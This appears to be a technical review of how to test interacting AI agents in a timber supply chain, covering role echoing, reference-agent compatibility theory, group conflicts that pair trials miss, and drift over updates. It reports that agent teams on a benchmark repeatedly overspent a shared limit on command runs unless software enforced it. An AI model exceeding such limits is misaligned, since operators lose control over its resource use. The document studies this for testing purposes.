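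The measured rates depend on the grader. GPT-4o graded the conversations and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 150 of them. On another sample, it labelled 28% of conversations as echoing, while GPT-4.1 labelled 46% of the same ones that way. The customer agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. Since both sides of every conversation were language models, the study doesn't show how often the same agents would lose their roles with a human or a scripted partner.

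Requiring every message to state the sender's role in a separate field reduced echoing to about 9%, but the team tested this only on GPT and Claude models, not on the Gemini models, one of which had the highest echoing rate. Such a field would be a simple precaution for the timber firms. The tester should also check the terms of each deal against both firms' instructions, because a retailer's agent that starts selling timber to its own supplier may still complete the order.

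### Testing against published reference agents

Pair trials become hard to organise as the number of firms grows. Every update requires new trials with each partner's current versions, and firms may be unwilling to share their agents. Li and colleagues propose that a regulator publish a set of reference agents, called a seed. Each developer would then test new versions only against the seed. It is hard to know what a pass implies about how two agents will behave together if they have never been tested with each other.

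Li and colleagues require the seed to be compatible, meaning that no arrangement of its members gives an unacceptable outcome. They call an agent seed-compatible if the seed is still compatible after that agent joins it. An agent is future-proof if any compatible set that contains the seed stays compatible after the agent joins. Future-proof agents are therefore compatible with one another, but agents that are only seed-compatible may not be.

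Points in a plane illustrate the difference. Suppose a set of points is compatible if no two are more than 1 metre apart. With one seed point, every point within 1 metre of it is seed-compatible. But two of these points can lie on opposite sides of the seed, up to 2 metres apart, and so be incompatible. Only the seed point is future-proof, because any other point is more than 1 metre from some seed-compatible point on the opposite side of the seed.

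Adding a second seed point a metre from the first leaves fewer seed-compatible points but makes more points future-proof. For example, the midpoint between the seeds is within 0.87 metres of every point still seed-compatible. A third seed point can form an equilateral triangle with the first two. Any two points within a metre of all three corners are also within a metre of each other, so every seed-compatible point is then future-proof.

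The same problem can arise with orders. Suppose the only reference agent always states both the dispatch date and the arrival date. A retailer's agent that uses "deadline" to mean the arrival date passes when tested with it, and so does a supplier's agent that reads "deadline" as the dispatch date. When the retailer's agent orders timber from the supplier's agent, the timber arrives late. An agent that always states both dates, and asks whenever a message contains only one, can work with either convention.

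### The closure theorem

Call a compatible set maximal if adding any other agent would make it incompatible. Each maximal set follows one convention, such as driving on the left or driving on the right. If $F_0$ is the seed and $\mathcal{M}(F_0)$ is the collection of all maximal compatible sets that contain it, Li and colleagues prove that

$$\text{seed-compatible agents} = \bigcup_{F \in \mathcal{M}(F_0)} F, \qquad \text{future-proof agents} = \bigcap_{F \in \mathcal{M}(F_0)} F$$

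An agent is seed-compatible if it belongs to at least one of the maximal sets, and future-proof if it belongs to all of them. The intersection of all the maximal sets is the closure of the seed.

To prove the second equation, first suppose an agent belongs to every maximal set. Any compatible set that contains the seed lies inside some maximal set, which also contains the agent. Every subset of a compatible set is compatible, so the agent can join the smaller set without making it incompatible. Conversely, a future-proof agent must be able to join every maximal set. Adding a new member to a maximal set would make it incompatible, so the agent must already belong to each one.

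This also explains why a larger seed admits more future-proof agents. A new reference agent eliminates every maximal set that doesn't contain it. The fewer sets remain, the more agents they can have in common, so the closure grows or stays the same, but fewer agents pass the test against the seed. If the regulator adds a reference agent that sends only a "deadline" and means the arrival date, agents that read it as a dispatch date will fail, so agents that read it as an arrival date no longer have to work with them. Once only one maximal set remains, all the agents that pass are compatible with one another.

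### Warehouse robots

Li and colleagues applied the theory to simulated warehouse robots that plan routes the same way but differ in when they yield. Each robot's design determines which of eight nearby squares it checks, and the robot stops if another robot is in one of those squares. This gives $2^8 = 256$ possible designs. The simulation ran 360 tasks, with four to six robots on each of three corridor maps. A combination of designs was acceptable only if the robots never collided and all reached their goals in time.

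Only 38 of the 256 designs worked with copies of themselves. Of these, 18 gave way to the left, 16 to the right and 4 to both sides. Robots that gave way only to the left were bound to collide with robots that gave way only to the right. The 38 designs formed 96 maximal compatible sets. Most contained two designs, and the largest contained five. If a regulator approved all 38 because each worked with its own copies, the robots would probably collide or deadlock.

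The choice of seed had a large effect on how many designs were future-proof. Li and colleagues numbered the designs in the largest set from 1 to 5. With design 5 as the seed, there were six maximal sets that shared only design 5, so it was the only future-proof design. Adding design 2 to the seed left two maximal sets, and only designs 2 and 5 were future-proof. Adding design 1 instead left only the largest set, which made all five designs future-proof. Both enlarged seeds had two members, so the result depended on which reference agents the regulator chose as well as how many.

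### What to record

Li and colleagues could find these sets because they simulated the designs together. A developer who has only the seed may be unable to tell which agents are future-proof. The warehouse test records only whether the robots collided and whether they ran out of time, so every seed-compatible robot gets the same result. No rule based only on those results can separate the future-proof robots from the others. If the seed belongs to several maximal sets, a rule that guarantees compatibility must therefore reject every robot. A full record of the robots' movements could help, for example by showing which side each one gives way to.

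A second case in the same work is a line of vehicles making an emergency stop, and it shows how much a more detailed result can add. The vehicles differ in how hard they brake and how quickly they react, and the test records the smallest gap between them. The table shows the formulas' results for three vehicles travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart.

| Vehicle | Braking rate | Reaction delay | Braking distance | Total stopping distance |
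|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 33.3 m | 43.3 m |
| Gentle | 5 m/s² | 0.6 s | 40.0 m | 52.0 m |
| Sharp | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 25.0 m | 35.0 m |

Neither the gentle nor the sharp vehicle collides with the reference vehicle, whether it leads or follows, so a reference test that records only collisions would pass both. But when the gentle vehicle follows the sharp one, it needs 52 metres to stop and has only 45 (the sharp vehicle's braking distance plus the gap), so it would hit the sharp vehicle.

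Two reference vehicles stop 10 metres apart, but the gentle vehicle stops only 1.3 metres behind the reference, and the reference stops only 1.7 metres behind the sharp vehicle. Li and colleagues derive a rule that uses such gaps to identify every future-proof vehicle in this simple world. The reference vehicle must keep at least 10 metres behind a new vehicle. If no vehicle can brake harder than 8 m/s², a new vehicle must also keep at least 8.3 metres behind the reference. The sharp vehicle fails the first requirement and the gentle one fails the second.

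In the timber chain, the equivalent of a collision record is a note of whether the timber arrived on time. The messages contain more information, so the tester should store them too.

### Limits of seed testing

Both cases are small simulated worlds where two numbers or eight yes-or-no choices fully describe an agent. The closure depends on the whole range of possible agents, and nobody can list all the ways a language-model agent might behave. Developers would therefore have to approximate the closure cautiously and reject some agents that are in fact future-proof.

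The theory also assumes a fixed range of possible agents. A new design can create a new maximal set that excludes an agent that used to be future-proof. That agent loses its guarantee even though neither it nor the seed has changed. The regulator can counter this by enlarging the seed, but Li and colleagues have no general method for choosing which agents to add.

Randomness weakens the guarantee further, because even after 300 successful trials with a reference agent, the failure rate could still be about 1%. The reference agents must also stay fixed, and as with graders, open-weight models are the most secure way to ensure this.

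For now, a seed is most useful for finding updates that should not go into service. If a new version of the retailer's agent can't complete orders with an agreed reference supplier, the retailer has good reason to hold it back. An update that passes still needs trials with the agent versions the retailer's actual partners use.

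## Conflicts that pairwise tests cannot find

Three agents can pass every pairwise test and still fail as a group. Suppose A, B and C each choose one of two settings. A must match B, B must match C, and A must differ from C. The agents can meet any two of these requirements at once, but not all three, because if A and C both match B, they also match each other.

An update could cause this in the timber chain. Suppose each firm's agent can use "deadline" for either the dispatch date or the arrival date, as long as it keeps to one meaning throughout an order. Before the update, every pair of agents must use the same meaning. The haulier's updated agent then sends the retailer a delivery notice that also states a deadline. The retailer's yard needs both dates, so the notice must give the one that the order leaves out. The retailer's and haulier's agents must now use different meanings, while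 the other two pairs must still use the same one.

In a pair trial, any two of the agents can manage this. When all three handle the same order, at least one pair always fails:

| Retailer's meaning | Supplier's meaning | Haulier's meaning | Pairs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrival | arrival | arrival | retailer and haulier |
| arrival | arrival | dispatch | supplier and haulier |
| arrival | dispatch | dispatch | retailer and supplier |
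| arrival | dispatch | arrival | all three |

If the retailer's agent means dispatch, the same table applies with the two words swapped. The pair trials pass because the supplier's agent can use one meaning with the retailer's agent and the other with the haulier's. Trials against published reference agents could also miss the conflict, since they never run the three firms' own agents together.

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) uses the same contradiction between A, B and C to introduce results on when such conflicts can arise. Much of the mathematics comes from older work on databases and other fields. Heng applies it to AI agents and adds ten studies.

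### Chains, hubs and loops

Whether pairwise agreement is enough depends on the shape of the network formed by linking every two agents that must agree on something. If the network is a tree, which has no loops, pairwise agreement guarantees that the whole group can agree. If it contains a loop, requirements can pass every pairwise check and still conflict overall, though a particular loop may have no such conflict. *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (Beeri, Fagin and colleagues, 1983) proved the underlying result for database tables that share columns.

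A tree is safe because each new agent joins through a single link, however long the chain. Suppose the haulier's agent deals only with the supplier's. Once the retailer's and supplier's agents have settled on a meaning, the haulier's agent has to fit in only with the supplier's. In a triangle, the last link connects two agents that have already made their choices, and those choices may conflict.

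"Agreement" in this theorem is stricter than passing a pair trial, because the checks on both sides of an agent must allow that agent the same choices. Suppose the retailer's and supplier's agents can work together only with arrival dates, and the supplier's and haulier's agents only with dispatch dates. Both pair trials pass, yet the chain fails even though it contains no loop. A tester should therefore record which conventions worked in each trial as well as whether it passed.

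Language-model agents may choose differently from one order to the next, so the tester also needs a version of the theorem for probabilities. Vorob'ev proved one in 1962, and Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, show that it and the database theorem are cases of one general result. For three agents working on the same orders, the chances of disagreement must satisfy

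$$\Pr[A \neq C] \le \Pr[A \neq B] + \Pr[B \neq C]$$

because A and C can differ only if at least one of them differs from B. Suppose separate pair trials find disagreement on 1%, 2% and 30% of orders. Those three rates can't all hold when the agents work together, so at least one pair will behave differently in the group. This check needs no extra runs, although the tester has to allow for chance error in each rate. It becomes harder when agents have many possible choices. In *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency*, the same two researchers prove that deciding whether tables of counts fit together is NP-complete even for a triangle, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of choices grows.

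Reorganising the work can remove a loop. If one shared order record holds both dates, and each agent checks its messages against that record, the connections form a star, which is a tree and so has no loops. Heng suggests that this is why teams with a central coordinator often work well. But the coordinator must hold the shared data itself, because a lead agent that receives only summaries may miss the same conflicts as the other agents.

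Testing groups of three instead of pairs would find the timber conflict, but it would not be enough for every system. For example, six firms might form a ring in which each deals only with its two neighbours. Five neighbouring pairs need matching settings and the sixth pair needs different ones. If any firm is absent, the ring is broken and the other five can work together, so only a trial with all six fails. The same construction works for a ring of any length, so no fixed group size is always enough. The ring is a simple case of the parity puzzles that Tseitin used in logic in 1968.

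A tester who knows the links can test the whole ring, but a monitor that samples small groups at random could never find this conflict. If the firms have written down their requirements, a computer can check them without trials. For $n$ agents with $d$ options each, the check takes roughly $n\,d^{\,w+1}$ steps, where the treewidth $w$ measures how densely the agents are linked. A chain has a treewidth of 1, so checking 100 agents in a chain with ten options each takes about 10,000 steps. Ten agents that all deal with one another have a treewidth of 9, so checking them with the same number of options each takes about 100 billion steps.

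### Translations that return the wrong value

Loops also matter when agents convert data from one form to another. Suppose the retailer's agent records lengths in metres, the supplier's in millimetres and the haulier's in inches. After an update, the haulier's agent divides millimetres by 25 instead of 25.4, but still converts inches to metres correctly. Heng gives the same error in a design team, where a 1-metre beam returns as 1.016 metres:

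$$1 \text{ m} \;\xrightarrow{\times 1000}\; 1000 \text{ mm} \;\xrightarrow{\div 25}\; 40 \text{ in} \;\xrightarrow{\times 0.0254}\; 1.016 \text{ m}$$

A 4.8-metre board would come back almost 8 centimetres longer if its length were converted to inches at 25 mm per inch and back at the correct 25.4. A round trip between the supplier's and haulier's agents does not reveal the error if both conversions use 25, because 1000 mm becomes 40 inches and then 1000 mm again.

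A network of reversible translations is consistent exactly when every loop returns its starting value. For units, let $h_i$ be the number of agent $i$'s units in one metre. A consistent conversion from agent $i$ to agent $j$ multiplies by $h_j/h_i$, and around a triangle these factors cancel:

$$\frac{h_2}{h_1} \times \frac{h_3}{h_2} \times \frac{h_1}{h_3} = 1$$

Conversely, if every loop gives 1, the tester can pick any agent's unit and work out the others by following the links, because every route to an agent gives the same answer. The theorem comes from work on group synchronisation, which reconciles measurements made in different frames of reference. The theorem also covers reversible changes of field names or data formats.

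Nobody has to follow every loop. The tester chooses just enough links to connect all the agents without forming a loop, carries a value along them, and makes one comparison on each remaining link. With $L$ links and $N$ connected agents, this takes

$$L - N + 1$$

comparisons, one for each independent loop. The timber triangle needs 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Ten agents that all exchange data have 45 links and need 36 comparisons, although their network contains 556,014 different loops. The same method finds the conflict over "deadline" if the tester writes +1 for "same meaning" and −1 for "opposite meaning", since the product around the triangle is −1.

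Heng confirmed this on simulated networks with 600 planted errors. Checks on single links found none of the errors, checks on every loop of up to six links found 66%, and one comparison per independent loop found all of them.

A failed comparison does not show which translation is wrong. The method misses errors that cancel out. If the haulier's agent used 25 millimetres to the inch in every conversion, 1 metre would return as 1 metre, but anyone outside the group who read its figures in inches would get the wrong length. The method also requires translations that lose no information, so a conversion that rounds to the nearest inch needs a tolerance.

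### A shared budget

Agents can exceed a shared limit without any loop. Suppose the retailer allows £10,000 a month for express charges. Its own agent can spend the money on storage, the supplier's on priority cutting and the haulier's on overnight trucks. Each agent checks only that its own charges stay within £10,000. If each spends £4,000, every agent passes its check and any two together stay within the limit at £8,000, but all three together spend £12,000. Comparing the agents' records reveals no contradiction, because no charge appears in more than one record.

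Updates can push a group over such a limit even when each agent changes only slightly. If each of the three agents used to spend £3,000 and now spends £3,500, the total rises from £9,000 to £10,500. All three updates would pass a test with a tolerance of £500 per agent.

The retailer can prevent overspending with a central ledger that rejects any charge that would take the total over £10,000, or it can give each agent a fixed quota. Quotas need no communication between the agents, but one agent can't use what another leaves unspent.

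Heng tested these remedies on TeamBench, a benchmark that divides a task among a planner, an executor and a verifier. All three agents ran on the same OpenAI model and shared a limit of 20 command runs. Heng ran five trials of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team shown the running total | 4 of 5 |
| Limit enforced by the software | 0 of 5 |
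| Fixed quotas for executor and verifier | 0 of 5 |

Ordinary teams made between 57 and 72 runs. Showing agents the total reduced the median from 70 to 29, but most teams still overspent. The zeros for enforcement and quotas follow from the design, since the software blocked further runs. Enforcement did not noticeably slow the work, with average progress of 0.87 out of 1 compared with 0.86 for ordinary teams, but with five trials each, the experiment could not have detected a modest loss.

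In an earlier attempt at enforcement, the software counted entries in an internal ledger, while the benchmark graded the number of shell commands. The safeguard made no difference, and the teams ran between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20. A tester should therefore check that a control counts the same thing as the limit it is meant to enforce.

### How often hidden conflicts occur

The best evidence on how often these conflicts occur comes from ontologies, structured vocabularies that define the concepts in a field. Matching programs link a term in one vocabulary to a term in another that seems to mean the same thing. Each set of links can look sound, yet following links through other vocabularies may lead from one term back to a different term in the original vocabulary. In one case, several programs' links implied that "Author" and "Author of paper" in the same vocabulary were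 identical.

Heng looked for such collisions in the published results of an annual matching competition, using seven vocabularies about academic conferences. Of 45 complete networks from 2018 to 2024, 23 (51%, 95% confidence interval 37% to 65%) contained a collision that checking vocabularies two at a time could not reveal. In the 2025 results, checking every group of three vocabularies found 78% of these hidden collisions, and finding the rest required checking longer chains.

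A collision is a warning sign rather than a proven error, because the test assumes that two terms in one vocabulary never mean the same thing. There is some evidence that the warnings are useful. In 2025, 42% of the links on these chains were missing from the expert reference answers, compared with 27% of other links, although those answers are incomplete.

In a second experiment, Heng gave AI agents 40 sets of links that each contained a hidden collision. A separate agent reviewed each pair of vocabularies, and the software merged their decisions. The agents removed most of the collisions without seeing the whole network, but collisions remained in 9 of the 40 merged results. A pairwise check found none of the nine, while a check of the whole network found them all. When one agent saw everything, no collisions remained. Because every set began with a collision, 9 in 40 does not estimate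 how often collisions occur naturally.

Repair was less successful than detection. The software alerted every agent on a faulty chain, and each removed its own link. The agents deleted 47 links to resolve nine conflicts, when one well-chosen deletion per conflict would have been enough. The score for matching the reference answers fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

These experiments come from one author, Heng, at Tote AI, a company that could benefit from the paper's argument. Heng fixed the designs of the agent experiments before scoring them, which makes selective reporting less likely. However, the panels are small, and the budget and merging experiments both used a single model. None of the experiments involved updating agents on separate schedules. They show that hidden conflicts exist and that pairwise checks miss them, but how often such conflicts occur in a supply chain like the retailer's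 remains unknown.

### When testing pairs is reasonable

Many kinds of requirement cannot conflict as a group if every pair is compatible. If each firm accepts an unbroken range of delivery days, and every two ranges overlap, at least one day suits everyone. This is the simplest case of Helly's theorem. Lists of separate options can conflict even when every pair is compatible. If the retailer's agent reads message formats 1 and 2, the supplier's reads 2 and 3, and the haulier's reads 1 and 3, every pair shares a format but no format works for all three.

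Comparing what agents have committed to also catches some conflicts. The pair trials for "deadline" passed because they tested whether each pair could agree on a meaning. On a live order, each agent has already chosen one meaning, and comparing those choices will find at least one incompatible pair. The same comparison would show that 40 inches is not 1 metre. It would not find the overspent budget, because no two agents share a figure to compare.

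Experience with large collections of separately maintained software suggests that such conflicts can sometimes be found quickly. In the Linux distribution Debian, volunteers update thousands of packages independently, and each package lists the others it needs or conflicts with. Vouillon and Di Cosmo, in *Broken Sets in Software Repository Evolution*, describe groups of packages that worked together before an update but cannot all be upgraded. In February 2012, for example, a new English language pack temporarily made a text-recognition program impossible to install for English. Finding such groups is very hard in theory, but their tool compares two major releases in seconds, partly because real repositories have a simple structure. In *On Software Component Co-Installability*, they reduced 28,919 Debian packages to 1,038 without losing any information about which can be installed together.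 Their method depends on the published lists of needs and conflicts, which AI agents rarely have. The timber firms could make similar checks possible by publishing the formats and date conventions that each version of their agents accepts.

The strongest case for testing pairs comes from studies of software faults. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions together triggered each failure. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. For an early web browser and server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Pairwise tests were less effective on a NASA planning system, finding over 80% of some kinds of planning fault but only about half of the faults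 in its engine and interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore says that testing all pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors.

These figures don't transfer directly to AI agents. The factors were settings and inputs of one program, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when behaviour depends on the order of events, as it does in a negotiation. "Testing all pairs" also means something different in this research. The tester chooses settings so that every pair of values appears in some test, but each test runs the complete system, whereas a pair trial leaves out the third agent.

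The timber firms could use the same approach. With three versions of each agent in service, running nine of the 27 combinations is enough to include every pair of versions. Each cell gives the haulier's version for one run:

| | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 | Supplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer 1 | Haulier 1 | Haulier 2 | Haulier 3 |
| Retailer 2 | Haulier 2 | Haulier 3 | Haulier 1 |
| Retailer 3 | Haulier 3 | Haulier 1 | Haulier 2 |

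Because all three agents take part, any of these runs would reveal a conflict over "deadline" among the versions it includes. The runs could still miss a fault that occurs only with one particular version of each agent, since they leave out 18 combinations. Each combination also needs enough orders to measure its success rate.

Pair trials alone are reasonable when the agents form a chain or share a central record, the trials confirm that neighbouring pairs use the same conventions, and software enforces any shared limit. They are also a useful, low-effort first test of every update. If the agents form a loop, as in the timber example, a change to a shared convention calls for at least one trial with all of them. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures between firms' agents lie beyond any single organisation's controls. That applies here, because the retailer can't arrange this trial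 without the other two firms. Until they agree, it can at least ask both partners to state the dispatch and arrival dates separately on every live order and compare them before the truck leaves.

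## How small updates add up, and which version to compare against

An agent can pass a drift test after every update and still end up far from the version its owner first approved. This happens when the tester compares each new version only with the one before it, because each update can then add as much change as the test tolerates.

### Sixteen updates of 1 point

Suppose each update changes how often the retailer's agent reads an unlabelled deadline as an arrival date, always by exactly 1 percentage point. Suppose also that the tester allows a change of up to 2 points per update and can measure the rate exactly, so chance plays no part. The agent would then pass the test after each of 16 updates.

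How far it has moved depends on the directions of the changes. If every update raises the rate, the agent is 16 points from its starting point. If each update is equally likely to raise or lower the rate, the changes partly cancel and the typical distance is $\sqrt{16} = 4$ points. ("Typical" here means the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared distance.) The supplier's agent may have 16 updates of its own, with these results if both agents started at the same rate:

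| Movement | Each agent's distance from its start | Gap between the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, in the same direction | 16 points | 0 |
| Steady, in opposite directions | 16 points | 32 points |
| Random and independent | about 4 points | about 5.7 points |

The last figure is $\sqrt{16 + 16}$, because the gap reflects 32 independent changes.

Real updates probably mix the two patterns. If an update moves the rate by $m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $s$ around that average, the typical distance after $n$ updates is

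$$\sqrt{(nm)^2 + n s^2}$$

With $m = 0.25$ and $s = 1$, the steady and random parts each contribute 4 points after 16 updates. After 100 updates, the steady part contributes 25 points and the random part 10. A weak but consistent push, like the training that led Cursor's Composer to ask more clarifying questions, therefore matters more in the long run than larger changes in random directions. At Composer's fastest pace of one checkpoint every five hours, 16 updates take just over three days.

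The accumulated change is also much easier to detect than any single step. If an agent accepts 80% of quotes, detecting a 1-point fall with 80% power takes about 25,000 independent answers from each version, while detecting a 16-point fall takes about 120. A small test against the first version can therefore detect a change that no practical test of a single update would show.

Disagreement on individual orders can accumulate too. Abbas and colleagues define their drift measure between consecutive versions. Suppose each update changes the outcome of 2% of orders. If it is a different 2% every time, the agent disagrees with its first version on 32% of orders after 16 updates. If the same orders switch back and forth between two outcomes, the agent fully agrees with its first version after 16 updates. The 16 measurements are the same in both cases, so only a comparison with the first version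 can tell them apart.

### What happens over several real releases

Few studies follow the same models through more than one update. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested 12 checkpoints, made up of three successive generations each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. Every checkpoint answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, bias and safety, with three wordings of the prompt. The scores on BBQ, which tests whether stereotypes influence a model's answers, show how varied the paths were:

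| Model line | First generation | Second | Third | Change from first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 40.8% | 56.3% | 63.5% | +22.7 points |
| Qwen | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% | +2.3 points |
| Mistral | 49.7% | 56.2% | 61.3% | +11.6 points |
| Gemma | 31.7% | 30.3% | 65.0% | +33.3 points |

Across the five benchmarks, scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance if nothing had changed. Nearly half of the changes were decreases. Between the first and third generations, the published scores differ by an average of 10.8 points. Two 8-point steps in the same direction would give 16 points, and two in random directions would give about 11.3, so the scores moved more like a random walk than a steady drift, although two steps per line are too few to be sure.

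The average gap between the four lines barely changed, from 8.7 points in the first generation to 8.4 in the third. But the gap on the truthfulness benchmark grew from 4.9 to 16.4 points, while the gap on recognising toxic statements shrank from 12.9 to 4.1. A tester who tracked only the average would have missed the growing gap on truthfulness.

These were new generations, up to nine months apart and sometimes different in size, so the changes between them are weak evidence of how much a routine update changes a model. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and the team used modified forms of four of the five benchmarks. The chance figure also assumes that results are independent, although every checkpoint answered the same questions. Even so, the 8-point average stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 when the team left out one benchmark or model line at a time or scored more strictly. Fan and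 colleagues reasonably conclude that a score applies to one checkpoint on one date, and that testers should measure it again after every materially new release.

Total scores also understate how much has changed. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, asking each question several times. It found that a minor update reliably changed the results on 21% of the questions and a new generation on 28%, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the total score. Asking each question only once would have missed 42% of the reliably changed questions. To measure accumulated change, the retailer therefore needs the first version's results on every order, preferably from at least three runs, as well as its total score.

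The arithmetic above assumes that the effects of updates add up, but an update can also change the effect of later ones. *Third Eye* (2026) describes 32 training runs on two small models, in which the selected updates had almost no average effect at first (+0.016 points), although the 95% interval of −1.3 to +1.3 points was too imprecise to show that they were harmless. After another update, the same versions were 1.76 points worse off. Most of that loss came from the Llama model, while the Qwen model barely changed. The later decline is a reason to repeat the test against an old version even if every recent update looked neutral.

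*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger effects, but all of them come from simulation. In 847 simulated workflows, task success was 87.3% for stable groups of agents and 50.6% for groups that had drifted over many interactions. The simulation also supplied the labels used to judge whether an answer was correct. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how quickly deployed agents drift.

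### Bio-creep

Medical statisticians encountered this problem before AI developers did. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recent one to pass, each accepted drug can be slightly worse than the last. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether software updates could cause the same decline. One of their examples is ContaCT, which alerts a specialist when a brain scan may show a blocked large blood vessel. Its sensitivity, the share of blockages it flags, was 87%. Its specificity, the share of scans without a blockage that it does not flag, was 89%. An update can easily improve one and worsen the other, so a rule that allowed no loss in either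 would block many useful updates.

Their rule accepts a new version if it is better on at least one measure and not much worse on any. If $m_k$ is the score on measure $k$ and $\varepsilon$ is the margin, the conditions are

$$m_k(\text{new}) \ge m_k(\text{old}) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(\text{new}) > m_k(\text{old}) \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 for both sensitivity and specificity. In one simulation, each proposed update worsened one measure by 0.025 and improved the other by 0.0125, and the two measures took turns. Starting from 0.80 on both, the true scores would develop like this if every update passed:

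| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| After 1 update | 0.7750 | 0.8125 |
| After 2 updates | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| After 3 updates | 0.7625 | 0.8000 |
| After 4 updates | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |
| After 20 updates | 0.6750 | 0.6750 |

Each version is acceptable compared with the one before it, since the loss is only half the margin and the other measure improves. But every two updates lower both measures by 0.0125, so 20 updates cost

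$$10 \times (0.025 - 0.0125) = 0.125$$

on each measure. Among 1,000 patients with a blockage, the original would miss 200 and the final version 325. A direct comparison with the original would reject the software after the second update, because it is then worse on both measures.

A manufacturer could cause this decline without meaning to. Feng and colleagues mention developers who simplify a model to make it cheaper or easier to interpret, or who repeatedly fit their models too closely to the training data. The timber firms could cause a similar decline by alternately making their agents faster and more cautious, with each change undoing more than the previous one gained.

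### Testing against the last, the first or every approved version

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies, running each simulation 50 times. Two of the policies use an ordinary test at a 5% error level, one comparing each new version with the last approved version and the other with the first. Another policy compares the new version with every previously approved version, from oldest to newest, and rejects it at the first failure. This policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. That limit requires stricter tests because errors accumulate when testing is repeated.

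The table gives sensitivity, and the results for specificity are nearly the same. The first two columns of results show the final version, and the last column shows the average over the whole run.

| Policy | Gradually worsening updates (final) | Updates that rise and fall in quality (final) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
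| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Test against all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Accept everything | no better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |

With gradually worsening updates, the policy that tests against the most recent version let through about nine updates in 200 periods and lost roughly 7 points on both measures. Most proposals did not pass, probably because the test could not confirm such small improvements, so the loss was smaller than the calculation above suggests. The policies that test against the first version or all approved versions each let through only about one update and lost about 1 point.

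Testing against the first version did badly when quality rose and fell. In this simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. Once the software's sensitivity had risen well above the original's 70%, a much worse version could replace it as long as it still beat the original. This policy approved about 42 updates, many of which made the software worse. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 76.6%, compared with 79.1% for testing against the last version and 78.7% for testing against all approved versions.

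Testing against all approved versions delays improvements. When each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, all the policies that allowed updates finished at about 80%, but testing against all approved versions took longer to get there. Its average sensitivity was 1.8 points lower than with tests against the last version and 3.7 points lower than with no tests. (The paper's text gives a 4-point difference between two policies' final versions, but the published table shows none.) In another simulation, where a model improved as it trained on more data, average sensitivity was 92.2% when every update was accepted and 82.5% when updates were tested against all approved versions, although both policies ended at about 95%.

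These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reference version, because the policy that uses all approved versions also applies stricter error limits. In the simulation where quality rose and fell, testing against the last version had a slight advantage, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its looser error level. They also tried a variant that relaxes its limits whenever a new version proves better than an earlier benchmark. It performed slightly better when improvements were large, at 75.7%, and about the same otherwise.

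### When the population changes

The error limits hold only if the patients and the way of collecting data stay much the same. Under these policies, a new version is tested on data that arrives after the developer proposes it, so that data must also represent later patients. If one version is better in winter and another in summer, a winter test can lead to the approval of a version that does worse for the rest of the year.

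Feng and colleagues simulated this with scores that rose and fell in cycles. Testing against all approved versions made few errors as long as every proposed version stayed worse than the current one throughout the cycle. In a harder case, where the proposals were worse on average but better at some points in the cycle, the same policy approved some of them. Average sensitivity was then 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. The difference was 14 percentage points by the end of the run, though part of this is due to where in the cycle the run ended.

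For the retailer, the mix of urgent and ordinary orders could have this effect. Suppose a new version succeeds on 95% of ordinary orders and 70% of urgent ones, while the old version succeeds on 90% of both. When a tenth of orders are urgent, the new version succeeds on 92.5% overall and looks better. When half are urgent, it succeeds on only 82.5% and looks worse. A fixed probe set prevents the result of the comparison from changing with the season, but only separate results for the two kinds of order show the trade-off.

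Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either of their error-controlled policies. They acknowledge that neither policy can control errors indefinitely without seriously slowing improvement. They suggest that experts carry out a thorough review every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between. An agent that changes every week would need such reviews far more often than a medical device.

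### Choosing the reference version

For measures where higher is always better, testing against all approved versions comes down to one comparison. If the new version may be at most $\varepsilon$ worse than each earlier version, then

$$m_k(\text{new}) \ge \max_j\, m_k(\text{version } j) - \varepsilon$$

The right-hand side is the best score so far minus the margin. The score can never be more than $\varepsilon$ below its best, however many updates follow. The tester should measure the best version again before relying on it, because the highest of many measured scores is usually partly due to luck.

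For some behaviours, neither direction of change is better. Reading "deadline" as an arrival date is no better than reading it as a dispatch date, as long as the firms agree. In such cases, the natural reference is the first versions tested together. If the retailer's and supplier's agents each stay within 5 points of their starting rates, the gap between them cannot grow by more than 10 points. If each update is instead compared only with the version before it, with a tolerance of 2 points, 16 updates to each agent could widen the gap by 64 points without failing a test.

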